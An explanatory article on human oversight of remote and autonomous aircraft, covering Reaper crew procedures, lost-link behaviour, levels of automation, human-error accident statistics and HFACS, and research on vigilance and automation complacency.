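# Human oversight of remote and autonomous aircraft: how it works, where it fails and who is responsible

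## What does a human operator do in a remote or autonomous aircraft?

The pilot of a remotely piloted aircraft sits in a ground control station, which may be a trailer beside the runway or a room on another continent, and operates the aircraft through displays, controls and radio links. Onboard computers do much of the flying, and nearly all of it on newer types. The pilot mostly sets goals, watches, approves actions and takes over when something goes wrong. Human oversight is the ability to notice what an automated aircraft is doing, judge it and change it in time. Oversight fails if the pilot spots a fault but cannot get a command to the aircraft before it crashes.

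The MQ-9 Reaper is a good aircraft for studying this work in detail because the US Air Force publishes its crew procedures and many of its accident reports. The Reaper is propeller-driven, has a 66-foot wingspan, and carries cameras, radar, missiles and bombs. According to the Air Force's *MQ-9 Reaper* fact sheet, the basic crew is a pilot, who controls the aircraft and commands the mission, and a sensor operator, who runs the sensors and guides the weapons.

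### One Reaper flight, three crews

Reapers usually fly under "remote split operations". A crew near the runway handles takeoff and landing over a line-of-sight radio link. A mission crew, normally in the continental United States, controls the aircraft by satellite in between. One flight can therefore pass from a launch crew to a mission crew to a landing crew, each with its own pilot and sensor operator.

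The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Manual 11-2MQ-9, Volume 3* (2023) sets out the crew's duties at each stage. The launch pilot taxis at no more than 10 knots on a taxiway while the sensor operator uses the targeting camera to look for obstacles. For takeoff, the sensor operator must select a different camera from the pilot's, which leaves the crew with a working picture if one camera fails. The pilot may fly the takeoff by hand or let the software do it. Either way, the sensor operator follows the flight path during departure and tells the pilot about any deviation from the air traffic clearance.

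The mission crew then takes over the aircraft. Air Force rules class this handover as a critical phase of flight, like landing or a weapons attack, so a qualified person must occupy each seat. Before taking control, the receiving pilot must know the state of both the aircraft and the ground control station. The receiving pilot is responsible for every item on the checklist, even if a colleague set up the cockpit in advance.

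For hours after that, the crew may have little steering to do. The autopilot holds altitude and follows the route. Above 2,000 feet, outside the critical phases of flight, one pilot is enough and the sensor operator's seat may be empty. At least once an hour, the crew checks the fuel, oil, electrical power, data link, engine and "emergency mission", a stored route that the aircraft flies on its own if it loses contact.

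People are involved in nearly every step of an attack. The crew must positively identify the target before releasing a weapon. The pilot controls the master arm switch and the trigger, and normally leaves both off until the moment of an intended release. For laser-guided weapons, a sensor operator must operate the laser that marks the target.

Crews also change during a flight. A pilot of the Predator, the Reaper's smaller predecessor, told Aviation Today (2017) that the sensor operator swaps first, then the pilot. The U.S. Air Force manual allows only one seat to change at a time, so that somebody is always watching the aircraft. Task & Purpose's *Details in an Air Force crash report open window on drone flights* (2025) describes a Reaper flight over the Mediterranean in December 2024, controlled by a crew in Missouri that had already changed pilots once and sensor operators once. About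 four hours after launch, the first pilot came back to take over again. As the two pilots reviewed the flight, the engine lost all torque within one second. The pilot who was flying stayed at the controls, and the crew ran emergency checklists and tried flying from the other workstation, which could also control the aircraft. The propeller had separated from the engine, and the Reaper hit the sea 23 minutes after the first warning, with investigators later finding no crew error.

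On an ordinary return, the mission crew hands the aircraft to a landing crew. At Kanoya Air Base in Japan, on 22 August 2023, this happened about 16 minutes before touchdown. The landing pilot had intended to let the software land the aircraft, but the approach was too high, so the pilot landed it by hand, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Abbreviated Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report*. The touchdown was normal, but the command link dropped three seconds later, and the aircraft crashed half a minute after that.

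The sensor operator acts as a check on the pilot during landing, whether or not the software is flying. For example, if the aircraft is below 50 feet and descending steadily at more than 800 feet per minute, the sensor operator must call for a go-around, which means abandoning the landing and climbing away. They must then look at the pilot's controls and confirm that throttle and pitch are set for a climb.

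This three-crew pattern is loosening. Until a test in July 2021, every Reaper takeoff and landing needed a specialised crew at the airfield, according to Air Combat Command, which supplies the Air Force's combat units. Munguia, in *SLR*, an Air Force article on satellite launch and recovery, reports that distant crews can now start, taxi, take off and land the aircraft. A spokesperson for the Reaper training wing said in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *MQ-9 Pilots Learn To Take Off and Land Via Satellite* that the system still requires a human crew to ensure safety of flight. But that crew has little freedom to act. Commanders may authorise suitably equipped aircraft to land automatically in zero visibility. Once such an approach has begun in cloud, the pilot may disengage the system only for safety or on an air traffic controller's instruction.

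### Delivery drones and uncrewed fighters

Delivery drones do a simpler job and require less of their operators. At companies such as Wing and Zipline, software plans the route, flies it, lowers the parcel and brings the aircraft home. A remote pilot in an operations centre watches a map and a list of alerts, often for several aircraft at once, and intervenes with broad commands such as "return" or "land". The number of aircraft one pilot can watch depends heavily on how often the pilot has to intervene.

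The US Air Force intends fighter pilots to direct uncrewed jets, called collaborative combat aircraft, while flying their own aircraft. In October 2025 an F-22 pilot used a cockpit tablet to command an MQ-20 Avenger drone (Defense One, *The pilot of an F-22 just controlled a drone wingman in flight*, 2025). A year later an F-22 pilot directed a YFQ-44A, one of the new aircraft built for the programme. The pilot issued "high-level tactical directives" and the drone's software worked out the manoeuvres, according to D'Urso (2026) in *F-22 Controls Collaborative Combat Aircraft In Flight For The First Time*. In another trial with the MQ-20, the tasks included waypoints, a combat air patrol and an engagement with an airborne threat (Army Recognition, *U.S. Air Force pairs F-22 fighter with MQ-20 combat drone*). By November 2026 collaborative combat aircraft had also flown in formation with one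 another under autonomy software (Stassis, 2026, *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers*).

### The data link

All of this depends on a radio connection. The uplink carries commands to the aircraft, and the downlink brings back video and status readings. The Reaper has one system for line-of-sight radio and another for satellite links.

Link delay is the time a signal takes to travel between the pilot and the aircraft. A geostationary satellite orbits about 36,000 kilometres up, so a command relayed through one takes roughly a quarter of a second to cover the distance, and processing adds more. Wikipedia's *General Atomics MQ-9 Reaper* gives a rough figure of 1.2 seconds for a command to reach the aircraft. At 100 knots, a plausible approach speed, the Reaper covers about 60 metres in that time. The video the pilot sees is also delayed.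 These delays matter little in cruise but make it very hard to land by hand over a satellite link, so the Air Force has relied on local crews and now on automatic landing.

Lost link is the loss of the data connection between the control station and the aircraft. The connection may fail in only one direction, so a crew may still receive video from an aircraft that no longer receives commands.

Lost-link logic is the behaviour programmed into an aircraft for when its control link fails. If a Reaper's uplink stays down past a preset time, the flight computer takes over and begins the emergency mission, first climbing on a set heading if the aircraft is below a set altitude. The pilot regains control when the link returns, unless the aircraft was already flying autonomously when the link failed. Nobody can correct the aircraft while the link is down, so pilots must oversee it in advance by keeping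 the emergency route updated to avoid terrain, bad weather, threats and restricted airspace.

### Who is in the loop?

A pilot who steers continuously, correcting for gusts and drift, has direct control. In supervisory control, the person sets goals for an automated system, watches it and intervenes when necessary. The Kanoya pilot moved from supervisory to direct control during one approach.

People often describe the same difference in terms of a loop of sensing, deciding and acting. In debates about weapons, a person is *in the loop* if the machine waits for their approval before it acts, *on the loop* if it acts unless they stop it, and *out of the loop* if it acts without anyone approving or being able to stop it. Psychologists who study pilots also use "out of the loop" for someone who has formal authority over the automation but has lost track of what it is doing. Many accidents begin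 with a supervisor who is on the loop in the first sense but out of it in the second.

Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has long argued that the choice is one of degree. Sheridan and William Verplank proposed a ten-level scale of automation in 1978, in a study of remotely operated undersea vehicles. Sheridan (2014), in *Automation as alien*, gives a nine-level version:

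| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help; the person does everything |
| 2 | Suggests many ways to do the task |
| 3 | Ranks them |
| 4 | Recommends one |
| 5 | Carries out its recommendation if the person approves |
| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Chooses and acts, and always informs the person |
| 8 | Chooses and acts, and informs the person only on request |
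| 9 | Chooses and acts, and ignores the person |

The older version has one more step near the top, at which the computer informs the person only if it determines that it should. The step from level 5 to level 6 reverses what happens when the operator does not respond. If the operator is distracted, confused or asleep, the computer takes no action at level 5 but goes ahead at level 6.

A single scale leaves out detail, because an aircraft does several kinds of work at once. *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (2000), by Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens, separates four functions that can each have their own level of automation: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting.

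On a Reaper strike mission, the automation of acquiring information is moderate, because the sensors collect images automatically but a person chooses where to point them. Software flags engine faults, but people do most of the analysis, such as judging whether a figure on the screen is a fighter or a civilian. People also decide whether to attack. Acting is split between people and machines. The autopilot flies the aircraft, the pilot pulls the trigger, and a laser-guided missile steers itself towards a spot that the sensor operator holds on the target. If the link fails, the automation of deciding and acting in flight rises almost to the top of the scale, because the computer follows its stored plan and nobody can veto it.

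General Atomics' *Predator B MQ-9 Reaper datasheet* lists the Reaper as "Remotely piloted or fully autonomous". Both labels are defensible but misleading. "Autonomous" suggests that the aircraft picks its own targets, which it does not do, and "remotely piloted" suggests that a person can always stop it, which is false during a lost link. A more informative description would state which functions are automated, to what level, and in which phases of flight.

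### Situation awareness

To supervise any of these functions, the operator needs an accurate picture of events, known as situation awareness. In the 1990s, human factors researcher Mica Endsley divided it into three levels: perceiving the relevant facts, understanding what they mean together, and anticipating what will happen next.

The crew in the Mediterranean accident performed well at all three levels. The pilots saw that the engine had lost all torque. When it did not respond to full throttle, the pilot in control understood that it would not recover, and then worked out that the aircraft could not glide as far as land. A failure at any level would have caused errors at the later ones. For example, a crew that read every gauge correctly but thought the fault was temporary might still have planned for a runway it could not reach.

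Distance makes each level harder. A remote pilot cannot feel vibration or acceleration or hear changes in the engine's sound, so nearly all information comes from cameras, gauges and warnings. A pilot who joins mid-flight must also use a briefing to understand the situation. Sheridan thinks switching off the automation does not solve this, because people need time to work out what has gone wrong, sometimes much longer than designers expect.

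### Supervisor or teammate?

Air Force officials often describe work with collaborative combat aircraft as "human-machine teaming", a phrase that Air Force Reserve Command used in June 2026. Teaming requires more than ordinary supervision, in which one side sets the goals and corrects the other. The partners must share a goal, adjust to serve it when the plan breaks down, predict what each other will do, and correct each other's mistakes. *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a "Team Player"* (2004), by Gary Klein and colleagues, sets out similar conditions. An aircraft that met them might hold back a routine question while its pilot dodged a missile, or challenge an order that would send it into the path of a friendly jet.

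Critics reply that present machines are tools. Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist, argues in *Human-Centered AI* (2022) that the teammate metaphor leads designers to imitate people when they should build devices that people can control, and that it blurs who is responsible for the result. A drone has no stake in the mission and cannot be held responsible for a mistake. Defenders of the term can say that it describes a design goal and does not mean that machines have minds. This is partly right, but the behaviours it describes do not require a teammate. For example, a machine can correct a human without being a partner, as F-16s already do with a system that pulls the aircraft up when its pilot is about to fly into the ground.

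The flight tests so far look more like supervision. In one, an F-15E and an F-16 flew with two XQ-58 drones to study the workload and situation awareness of a pilot managing several "autonomous teammates". Aerospace America's *Air Force pushes Collaborative Combat Aircraft from concept to combat readiness* reports that the team recommended ways to display the software's intent and status in the cockpit. Such displays help the pilot predict the drone, but they don't help the drone predict the pilot. In the F-22 demonstration, too, a person gave directives and software executed them. For now, such an aircraft will question a bad order, as a human wingman would, only if someone has programmed that particular check.

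## How large a part does human error play in the accident record?

Estimates of how often human error contributes to accidents with uncrewed aircraft range from 15% to 83%. The usual estimate for crewed aircraft is 70% to 80%, according to *A Summary of Unmanned Aircraft Accident/Incident Data* (Williams, 2004), a review for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The share depends heavily on which accidents are recorded and what the analyst counts as a human factor, so these figures do not show that remote pilots make fewer mistakes than pilots on board or that software would do better.

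### HFACS, level by level

Many of these studies use the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System, or HFACS, which Douglas Wiegmann and Scott Shappell developed from US Navy and Marine Corps accident reports. It builds on psychologist James Reason's "Swiss cheese" model, in which every layer of defence has holes and an accident happens when the holes line up. The holes can be active errors, which take effect almost at once, or latent conditions, such as a bad staffing decision, which may do no harm for years.

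In an invented example, a remote pilot inspecting a building site at dusk thinks a crane is farther away than it is and flies the drone into it. The pilot was in the eleventh hour of a shift, and the camera had a narrow view. Two colleagues had complained about the camera a month earlier, but their supervisor did nothing. The company had also stopped paying for a second person to stand on the site and watch the aircraft.

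| HFACS level | What it covers | Codes for the crane mishap |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Unsafe acts | Errors of skill, decision or perception; routine or exceptional violations | Perceptual error (misjudged distance) |
| 2. Preconditions | The operator's condition, personnel factors, the physical and technological environment | Fatigue; poor light; narrow camera view |
| 3. Unsafe supervision | Inadequate supervision, badly planned operations, failure to correct a known problem, supervisory violations | Failure to correct a known problem |
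| 4. Organisational influences | Resources, culture and procedures | No money for an observer |

That makes six codes for one accident. If the pilot had known that company rules forbade flying at dusk, the investigator would add a violation, because HFACS separates deliberate rule-breaking from error. The codes are not weighted, so an investigator can record that fatigue and the missing observer both contributed, but not how much each one did.

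### What the studies found

In a much-cited 2006 study, Anthony Tvaryanas and colleagues used HFACS to code ten years of US military mishaps and found human factors in 60.2% of them. In *Recurrent error pathways in HFACS data* (2008), Tvaryanas and Thompson applied principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds codes which tend to occur together, to the 48 Predator mishaps that involved the crew. Each of the four types of unsafe act was associated with its own cluster of latent failures. Two of these pathways, which covered 57% of the crew-related mishaps, were consistent with failures to perceive the situation correctly. The study traced most mishaps back to organisational factors and the technological environment. However, 48 cases is a small sample for an exploratory method, so the same clusters might not appear in a new one.

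Williams sorted each accident into one or more broad groups, such as human factors, maintenance or aircraft failure, instead of using HFACS. Williams then divided the human factors group by specific problem, such as a poor display, a weak alarm or a skipped procedure. Many of the records were only a sentence long, and the coding relied on the causes stated in the reports, the opinions of safety centre staff and Williams's own judgement.

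Williams analysed each fleet separately because their controls were so different, and the errors differed too. A pilot standing beside the runway landed the Army's Hunter and the Navy's Pioneer with a hand-held controller. Left and right are reversed for that pilot when the aircraft is flying towards them, and landing errors made up 46 of the Pioneer's 68 human factors accidents. The Army's Shadow landed automatically, so it had no such accidents, but its landing system failed in six of its 24 accidents. Predator crews had more trouble with procedures and consoles. To switch off the Predator's autopilot, a pilot had to go through four menus, which took about seven seconds.

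In a review of 152 civil drone accidents and incidents, by contrast, equipment problems were by far the most common cause. *UAV Accident Forensics via HFACS-LLM Reasoning* (2025) cites this result alongside the 60% military figure. *Identifying Human Factor Causes of Remotely Piloted Aircraft System Safety Occurrences* (2025) also found mostly technical causes in reports to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau. One author selected the reports in which a human factor was a leading cause and coded them with HFACS. Perceptual errors, nearly all of them misjudged distances, made up 29% of the unsafe acts, compared with 6% for crewed powered aircraft in Australia.

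In *Over a decade of UAV incidents*, Grindley, Phillips and colleagues (2024) applied the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS) to accidents from the databases of nine accident investigation organisations. They included only medium and large drones, and found a human factor in more than half of the accidents.

| Study | Sample | Period | Human factors present |
|---|---|---|---|
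| Tvaryanas and colleagues (2006) | 221 US military mishaps | 1994–2003 | 133 (60.2%) |
| Tvaryanas and Thompson | 95 Predator mishaps and incidents | 1997–2005 | 48 (51%) |
| Williams | 24 Shadow accidents | to 2004 | 5 (21%) |
| Williams | 239 Pioneer accidents | 1986–2002 | 68 (28%) |
| Williams | 32 Hunter accidents | to 2004 | 15 (47%) |
| Williams | 12 Predator accidents | 1999–2003 | 8 (67%) |
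| Civil review | 152 accidents and incidents | 2006–2015 | 15% |
| *Identifying Human Factor Causes of Remotely Piloted Aircraft System Safety Occurrences* | 290 Australian reports | 2008–2019 | 100 (34.5%) |
| Grindley and colleagues | 77 accidents, medium and large drones | 12 years to 2024 | 42 (55%) |

### Why the shares differ so much

Some of the spread comes from how studies define a human factor. In the Australian study, 24 of the 100 human factors cases were bird strikes or wind, which HFACS classes as "physical environment" at level 2. Without them, the human factors share drops from 34.5% to 26%. Williams left out maintenance mistakes because they did not involve the flight crew, but did include an accident in which a Global Hawk ran off a runway because a bug in the planning software had given it a taxi speed of 155 knots.

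Researchers also differ on whether to assign an accident more than one cause. The Pentagon's 2003 reliability study gave each failure a single cause, and human and ground error came to 17%. Williams would count a mechanical failure with a misleading display under both headings, so the percentages for one aircraft can add up to more than 100. The human share also depends on whether cases with no known cause are counted. These made up 35% of the civil review, and leaving them out raises the human share from 15% to 23%.

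Even for one aircraft, the human-error share depends on the sample. Williams found 67% using only the 12 most serious Predator accidents, while Tvaryanas and Thompson found 51% in a sample from overlapping years that included lesser mishaps and safety incidents. One more or one fewer accident attributed to human error would have changed Williams's figure by about eight percentage points.

The human share of accidents also depends on how many accidents have other causes. If a fleet has 60 accidents from equipment failure and 40 from human error, and better engines cut the equipment accidents to 20, the human share rises from 40% to 67% even though pilots make as many mistakes as before. The human share rose in this way in crewed aviation as aircraft became more reliable, and the same effect may explain part of the Predator's record. *Better Predator Operator Training Needed*, in Air & Space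 Forces Magazine, reports an analysis by research psychologist Robert Nullmeyer in which equipment was the main factor from 1997 to 2006 but human error caused 83% of more recent mishaps. The mishap rate was rising at the time, though, so better equipment cannot be the whole explanation.

The ground control station may affect human error more than the aircraft does. Taranto (2013), in *A Human Factors Analysis of USAF Remotely Piloted Aircraft Mishaps*, compared 88 human error mishaps of the Predator and the Reaper, which differ in size and speed but used the same control station. The kinds of human failure hardly differed between the two aircraft. Taranto concludes that human performance standards should apply to the station and not to the aircraft type. The evidence is suggestive at best, because the sample included no aircraft with a different station, and a moderate difference between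 the two aircraft could easily go undetected in 88 cases.

Some drone accidents are never recorded. In the United States, the pilot of a small drone must notify the FAA only of a serious injury or more than $500 of damage to other people's property, according to *UAV Accident Forensics via HFACS-LLM Reasoning*. Most small operators in Australia need to report only deaths and serious injuries, so a drone that falls into an empty field may not appear in any database. The Australian study cites research from New Zealand in which more than 85% of drone incidents went unreported, mostly because the operator did not think them serious. The UK's Civil Aviation Authority also believes that drone operators under-report compared with crewed aviation, according to its *RPAS Safety Reporting Project*.

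It is hard to tell whether this raises or lowers the human share. Pilots wrote 96.6% of the Australian reports, and they may be more willing to report a failed motor than their own poor flying. But some clearly do report their own errors. In UK data for 2021, human error was the most commonly reported factor in loss-of-control events, at over 30%, according to the CAA's *You Have Control* (2023).

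### Did the human error cause the accident?

A level 1 code shows that somebody made a mistake before the crash. To find out how much the mistake mattered, you would also need to know how often people make it on flights that end safely, which accident databases don't record. Suppose crews skipped a checklist item before 60% of accidents. If they also skip one on 60% of uneventful flights, the figures would give no sign that skipping it raises the risk, but if they skip one on only 5%, it looks like a serious hazard.

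The databases also leave out the failures that operators caught. Suppose automation fails 100 times in a way that would destroy the aircraft, and the operators catch 95 of the failures. The databases will record only the other five, as crashes. Each crash will include a missed warning, so "human error" will appear in 100% of them. A company that removed its operators because of this figure would have 100 crashes instead of five.

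Hindsight makes the missed warnings look more obvious than they were. In the 1970s the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff showed that people who know how an event turned out judge that outcome more predictable than people who don't know do. An investigator who knows that the engine failed can go straight to the one temperature reading that was slowly rising. The crew had to pick it out from everything else on their screens, with no particular reason to look for it.

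For reasons like these, some researchers object to the category of "human error". David Woods, who studies how people work with complex systems, calls the label prejudicial, and he and his colleagues argue that it hides more than it reveals about how a system fails. Jens Rasmussen, an earlier safety researcher, held by contrast that if a system does worse because of something a person did, that is probably human error. Taranto describes both positions and sides with Reason, who sees error as a symptom of latent conditions in the wider system.

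Defenders of HFACS can reply that its upper levels exist to deal with this objection, because an investigator who works through all four levels has to ask about the supervisor and the budget as well as the pilot. Tvaryanas and Thompson did this, starting from crew errors, and found organisations and technology behind most of the mishaps.

This is a good reply for accidents that were properly investigated. Grindley and colleagues, who worked from accident investigators' files, found supervisory, organisational and external causes. The Australian study found no supervisory or organisational causes in any of its 100 human factors cases. It notes that small, owner-run businesses dominate the sector, which is probably part of the reason. But investigators had examined only ten of the 290 occurrences, and a pilot reporting that a drone hit a tree has little reason to mention the staffing budget.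 If the crane mishap had been reported in that way, the report might have yielded only one of the six codes.

Coding accidents for organisational causes as well as pilot error still leaves out the safe flights needed for comparison. Tired pilots and tight budgets are also present on many days when nothing goes wrong, so researchers need to compare how often these factors occur in accidents and in safe flights, just as they do for pilot error.

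Language models can now do some of the coding. *UAV Accident Forensics via HFACS-LLM Reasoning* tested seven models on 200 drone reports. The best setup scored 0.76 on F1, a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed and false codes, and performed about as well as human experts. This could make it practical to analyse thousands of minor incidents that nobody studies now, although it will not recover facts that the pilot left out of the report.

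### Accident rates since the early studies

Rates per flight hour avoid some of these problems, because the hours include flights that went well. The US military's most serious category is the Class A mishap, which covers deaths, destroyed aircraft and very costly damage. Taranto gives lifetime mishap rates of 7.58 per 100,000 flight hours for the Predator and 4.58 for the Reaper, up to the early 2010s. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports a Class A rate of 3.8 for all the Air Force's remotely piloted aircraft in fiscal year 2011, and Air Force Times reports 3.58 in 2016 and 2.91 in 2023. The 2023 rate for crewed aircraft was 1.18, so uncrewed aircraft still had about two and a half times as many serious accidents per hour.

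The improvement may be smaller than it looks, because the damage threshold for a Class A accident has risen. In 2004 the Army's threshold was $1 million, and the other services used very similar definitions. The threshold is now $2.5 million, so some accidents that once counted no longer do. The Air Force's yearly numbers are also so small that chance could explain much of the variation. It had four uncrewed Class A mishaps in 2022, nine in 2023, seven in 2024 and three by August 2025, according to *A $13 Million Military Drone Was Lost in the Mediterranean Sea* (2025).

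More recent rates for uncrewed aircraft are hard to find. As of August 2025, the Air Force had not updated its public Reaper mishap data since fiscal 2021 (Air & Space Forces Magazine, *Air Force Lost $13M Drone in Mediterranean After Propeller Fell Off*). The figures for 2026 combine crewed and uncrewed aircraft. By late May, the Air Force had recorded 11 Class A mishaps, its lowest rate this decade (Air & Space Forces Magazine, *New Aviation Mishap Task Force to Examine ‘Concerning’ Rise in Incidents*). But by late July, accidents across all the military branches had passed the total for 2025 (Gliha and Freeman, 2026, *Severe non-combat military aviation ‘mishaps’ up from 2025, data shows*). The Air Force also lost dozens of Reapers in Iran in 2026 (Aviation Week, *The U.S. Air Force Wants Safety Through Numbers For MQ-9 Replacement*), but combat losses need to be counted separately.

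The causes of accidents have changed with the equipment. The US has retired the Pioneer and the Hunter, ending the runway-side landings that caused so many of their accidents. Mechanical failures still occur. The Reaper that lost its propeller over the Mediterranean had a retaining ring with a "history of excessive wear and failure", and the ring was about halfway through its 3,000-hour replacement interval. In a simple tally, that accident would count as mechanical, but an HFACS coder might also examine the decision to set that interval.

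Grindley and colleagues found that decision errors were common in the more recent accidents to which people contributed. These errors were associated with problems in the technological environment and with "adverse mental states", an HFACS category that includes distraction, mental fatigue and complacency.

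## Why do people miss failures in automation they are watching?

People miss failures in automation they are watching mainly because failures are rare, the automation has usually worked, other tasks compete for their attention, and the display gives only a weak cue. Accident investigators may record a missed warning as distraction or complacency, but experimenters can produce the same misses in willing, healthy volunteers in well under an hour.

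### Bainbridge's ironies

Engineers keep people in charge of automated systems because nobody can foresee everything that might go wrong. The National Research Council's *Flight to the Future* (1997) gave this reason for keeping human controllers in automated air traffic control. People are more flexible and creative than software, so they can step in when it fails.

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why relying on a person to monitor automation is a weaker safeguard than it sounds. She wrote mainly about industrial plants, with some examples from the flight deck. Her argument starts with designers who regard the operator as unreliable and automate as much of the job as they can. They cannot automate all of it, so the operator gets whatever is left, which usually means watching the automation and taking over when it fails.

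Both tasks need knowledge that operators used to gain by doing the work. Someone who runs a process by hand learns how it responds and keeps track of its current state. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might arrive 15 to 30 minutes early to learn what the process was doing before they took control. An operator who must take over from automation in a hurry has no time for that and acts on very little information. Manual skill also fades without use, yet operators need more of it than usual when they take over, because something is already wrong.

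Bainbridge concluded from laboratory studies that even highly motivated people cannot pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which little happens. An automatic alarm therefore has to monitor the system, but then somebody has to notice if the alarm breaks. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Automation can also hide a fault by compensating for it. For example, an autopilot can keep correcting for ice building up on one wing, and the aircraft will look steady until the autopilot reaches its limit.

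Bainbridge also argued that a person asked to check a computer's decisions has been given "an impossible task". The computer is used because it can weigh more factors, and faster, than a person can. The person therefore cannot check each decision as it happens, and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. If human judgement was not good enough to make the decision, it is unclear why it should be good enough to overrule it. "Impossible" is too strong for many aircraft failures, because a pilot who could never recalculate a route can still see that the aircraft is descending towards a hill. The objection is most convincing when the operator has only the same data as the computer and less time to study it.

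The last irony is that the most successful automated systems may need the most spending on training, because they fail so rarely that their operators almost never practise handling failures on the job.

*The ironies of 'human factors'* (Hollnagel and Dekker, 2024) extends this criticism to the whole field. It objects to treating human variability as a defect, because people improvise to fill the gaps that designers and procedure writers leave. This is a good reason to keep people involved, but someone who improvises well in an emergency can still be slow to notice that one has begun.

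### The vigilance decrement

The research behind Bainbridge's half-hour limit began in the Second World War. British radar operators on long flights over the Bay of Biscay watched their screens for blips from German submarines. They were well trained and motivated, but they missed more blips as the watch went on, according to *Workload Transition*, a National Research Council book. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, a 2025 review, says the psychologist Norman Mackworth was commissioned in 1943 to study the problem.

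Mackworth designed a simple task that reproduced the monotony of radar work. Shalev describes this "Clock Test" in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*. For two hours, observers watched a six-inch pointer move around a blank dial in equal steps, and had to report the occasional jump of twice the usual length. They caught roughly 85% of the double jumps in the first half-hour and about three-quarters after that. This decline in detection over time is called the vigilance decrement.

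These results are milder than Bainbridge's summary of them. Observers still noticed most signals after 30 minutes, but the share they missed rose from about one in seven to about one in four, which is too high for engine warnings.

Observers also slow down. *The vigilance decrement*, another 2025 review, cites an early study in which response times grew over a watch of 40 to 50 minutes and improved after an interruption. Even an operator who notices every fault may notice some too late to save the aircraft.

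It is hard to know how far the laboratory figures apply to aircraft. The three typical curves in the review all come from tests with about 30 signals an hour, whereas a drone crew may go hundreds of hours without an engine failure. That should make real monitoring harder. But many real failures set off an alarm or change the aircraft's behaviour in ways much more obvious than a long step on a dial.

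Researchers also disagree about the cause. *Vigilance and Automation* (Wohleber et al., 2019) contrasts two views. Peter Hancock blames typical laboratory displays, which bore people and take away their sense of control, and thinks workplace displays can avoid this. Joel Warm and colleagues argued that automation makes a decline in vigilance more likely even with a good display, because people monitor the system instead of actively controlling it. Warm's group found such a decline in a study of drone control, so the effect isn't limited to the simple displays used in typical laboratory tests. But the study used one simulated control station, so it doesn't show that every display would have the same problem. Better displays might be enough if Hancock is right, but Warm's explanation implies that the operator's job has to change.

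### How rare failures lead to misses

An observer can miss a fault because it looks too much like normal operation, or because they saw something odd and decided it wasn't worth reporting. Signal detection theory, which engineers and psychologists developed in the 1950s, separates these two causes.

Reporting a real fault is a *hit*, and failing to report one is a *miss*. Reporting a fault that isn't there is a *false alarm*. *Sensitivity*, written d′, measures how well the observer can tell faulty operation from normal operation. The *response criterion* is how much evidence the observer requires before reporting a fault.

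Suppose a pilot checks an engine reading that fluctuates. Normal readings average 0 and faulty ones average 2, and both vary around their average in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Sensitivity is the distance between the averages in standard deviations, so d′ = 2. The curves overlap, which means that the pilot cannot catch every fault without raising some false alarms. A pilot who wants to make as few errors as possible should report a fault whenever the reading is above

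c = d′/2 + ln(normal readings per faulty reading)/d′

If half of all readings are faulty, the logarithm is zero and c is 1. If one reading in 100 is faulty, there are 99 normal readings for each faulty one. The logarithm of 99 is about 4.6, so c rises to 1 + 4.6/2, or 3.3. The table shows the expected results of using each criterion on 10,000 readings, of which 100 are faulty. It also includes a tired pilot whose sensitivity has dropped to 1.

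| Pilot | Sensitivity | Criterion | Faults caught | False alarms | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expects half the readings to be faulty | 2 | 1.0 | 84 | 1,571 | 1,587 |
| Expects one in 100 to be faulty | 2 | 3.3 | 10 | 5 | 95 |
| Tired, expects half to be faulty | 1 | 1.0 | 50 | 1,571 | 1,621 |

The pilot who expects faults to be rare sees as well as the one who expects them constantly, but misses 90 of the 100 faults. Even so, this pilot makes by far the fewest errors overall. An observer who is neither careless nor tired can therefore miss most failures simply because they have correctly learned that failures are rare.

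Minimising the number of errors is the wrong goal if a miss destroys the aircraft and a false alarm wastes a minute. If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the difference exactly offsets the rarity of faults, and the best criterion goes back to 1. The pilot would then catch 84 faults, but only about one report in 20 would be genuine. Continuing to investigate would take discipline, because a pilot who has found nothing 19 times may reasonably feel that the criterion is too low.

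The theory also helps researchers test why people detect fewer signals as a long watch goes on. Observers who become less sensitive catch fewer signals without raising fewer false alarms, whereas hits and false alarms both fall if observers become more cautious about reporting. Both fall in many vigilance experiments, which suggests that much of the decrement comes from a shift in criterion. In 1964 Peter Colquhoun and Alan Baddeley found that performance during the real task declined more steeply among people who had practised with frequent signals than among those who had practised with rare ones. This is what you would expect if observers misjudge how common signals are at first and then correct their estimate.

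A changing criterion is only part of the explanation. Raja Parasuraman showed in 1979 that sensitivity also falls when events come quickly and the observer must compare each one with a standard held in memory. Pilots also rely on memory when they judge whether a gauge reads higher than it did ten minutes ago.

### Automation complacency

Pilots have many things to watch, unlike the people in Mackworth's experiment, who had one. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) tested how people watch automation while they are busy with something else. They had 40 people fly a simulation on a personal computer, in two experiments. The participants' main task was to keep a target centred with a joystick and move fuel between tanks by hand. Meanwhile, software monitored four temperature and pressure gauges and corrected most of the faults.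 If the software missed one, the participant had ten seconds to notice that a pointer had shifted and press a key.

*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes the design in more detail. In this experiment, 24 adults worked through 12 ten-minute blocks, each containing 16 faults. Under constant reliability, the software caught the same number of faults in every block, either 14 (87.5%) or nine (56.25%). Under variable reliability, it alternated between 14 and nine from one block to the next.

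Participants caught about 82% of the software's failures when its reliability varied, but only about 33% when it was constant. The gap was clear after about 20 minutes. In the last two blocks, the researchers turned the software off. The constant-reliability group improved but still did worse than the other group, even though both had been equally good at spotting faults without the software during practice.

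Participants were not clearly better or worse at catching failures when the software consistently missed seven faults per block than when it consistently missed two. This does not fit an explanation based only on rarity, which predicts that people will catch more failures when there are more of them. The researchers suggested that participants who saw unchanging software judged it early and stopped revising that judgment. But the study split only 24 people among its conditions, so a real difference could easily have gone undetected.

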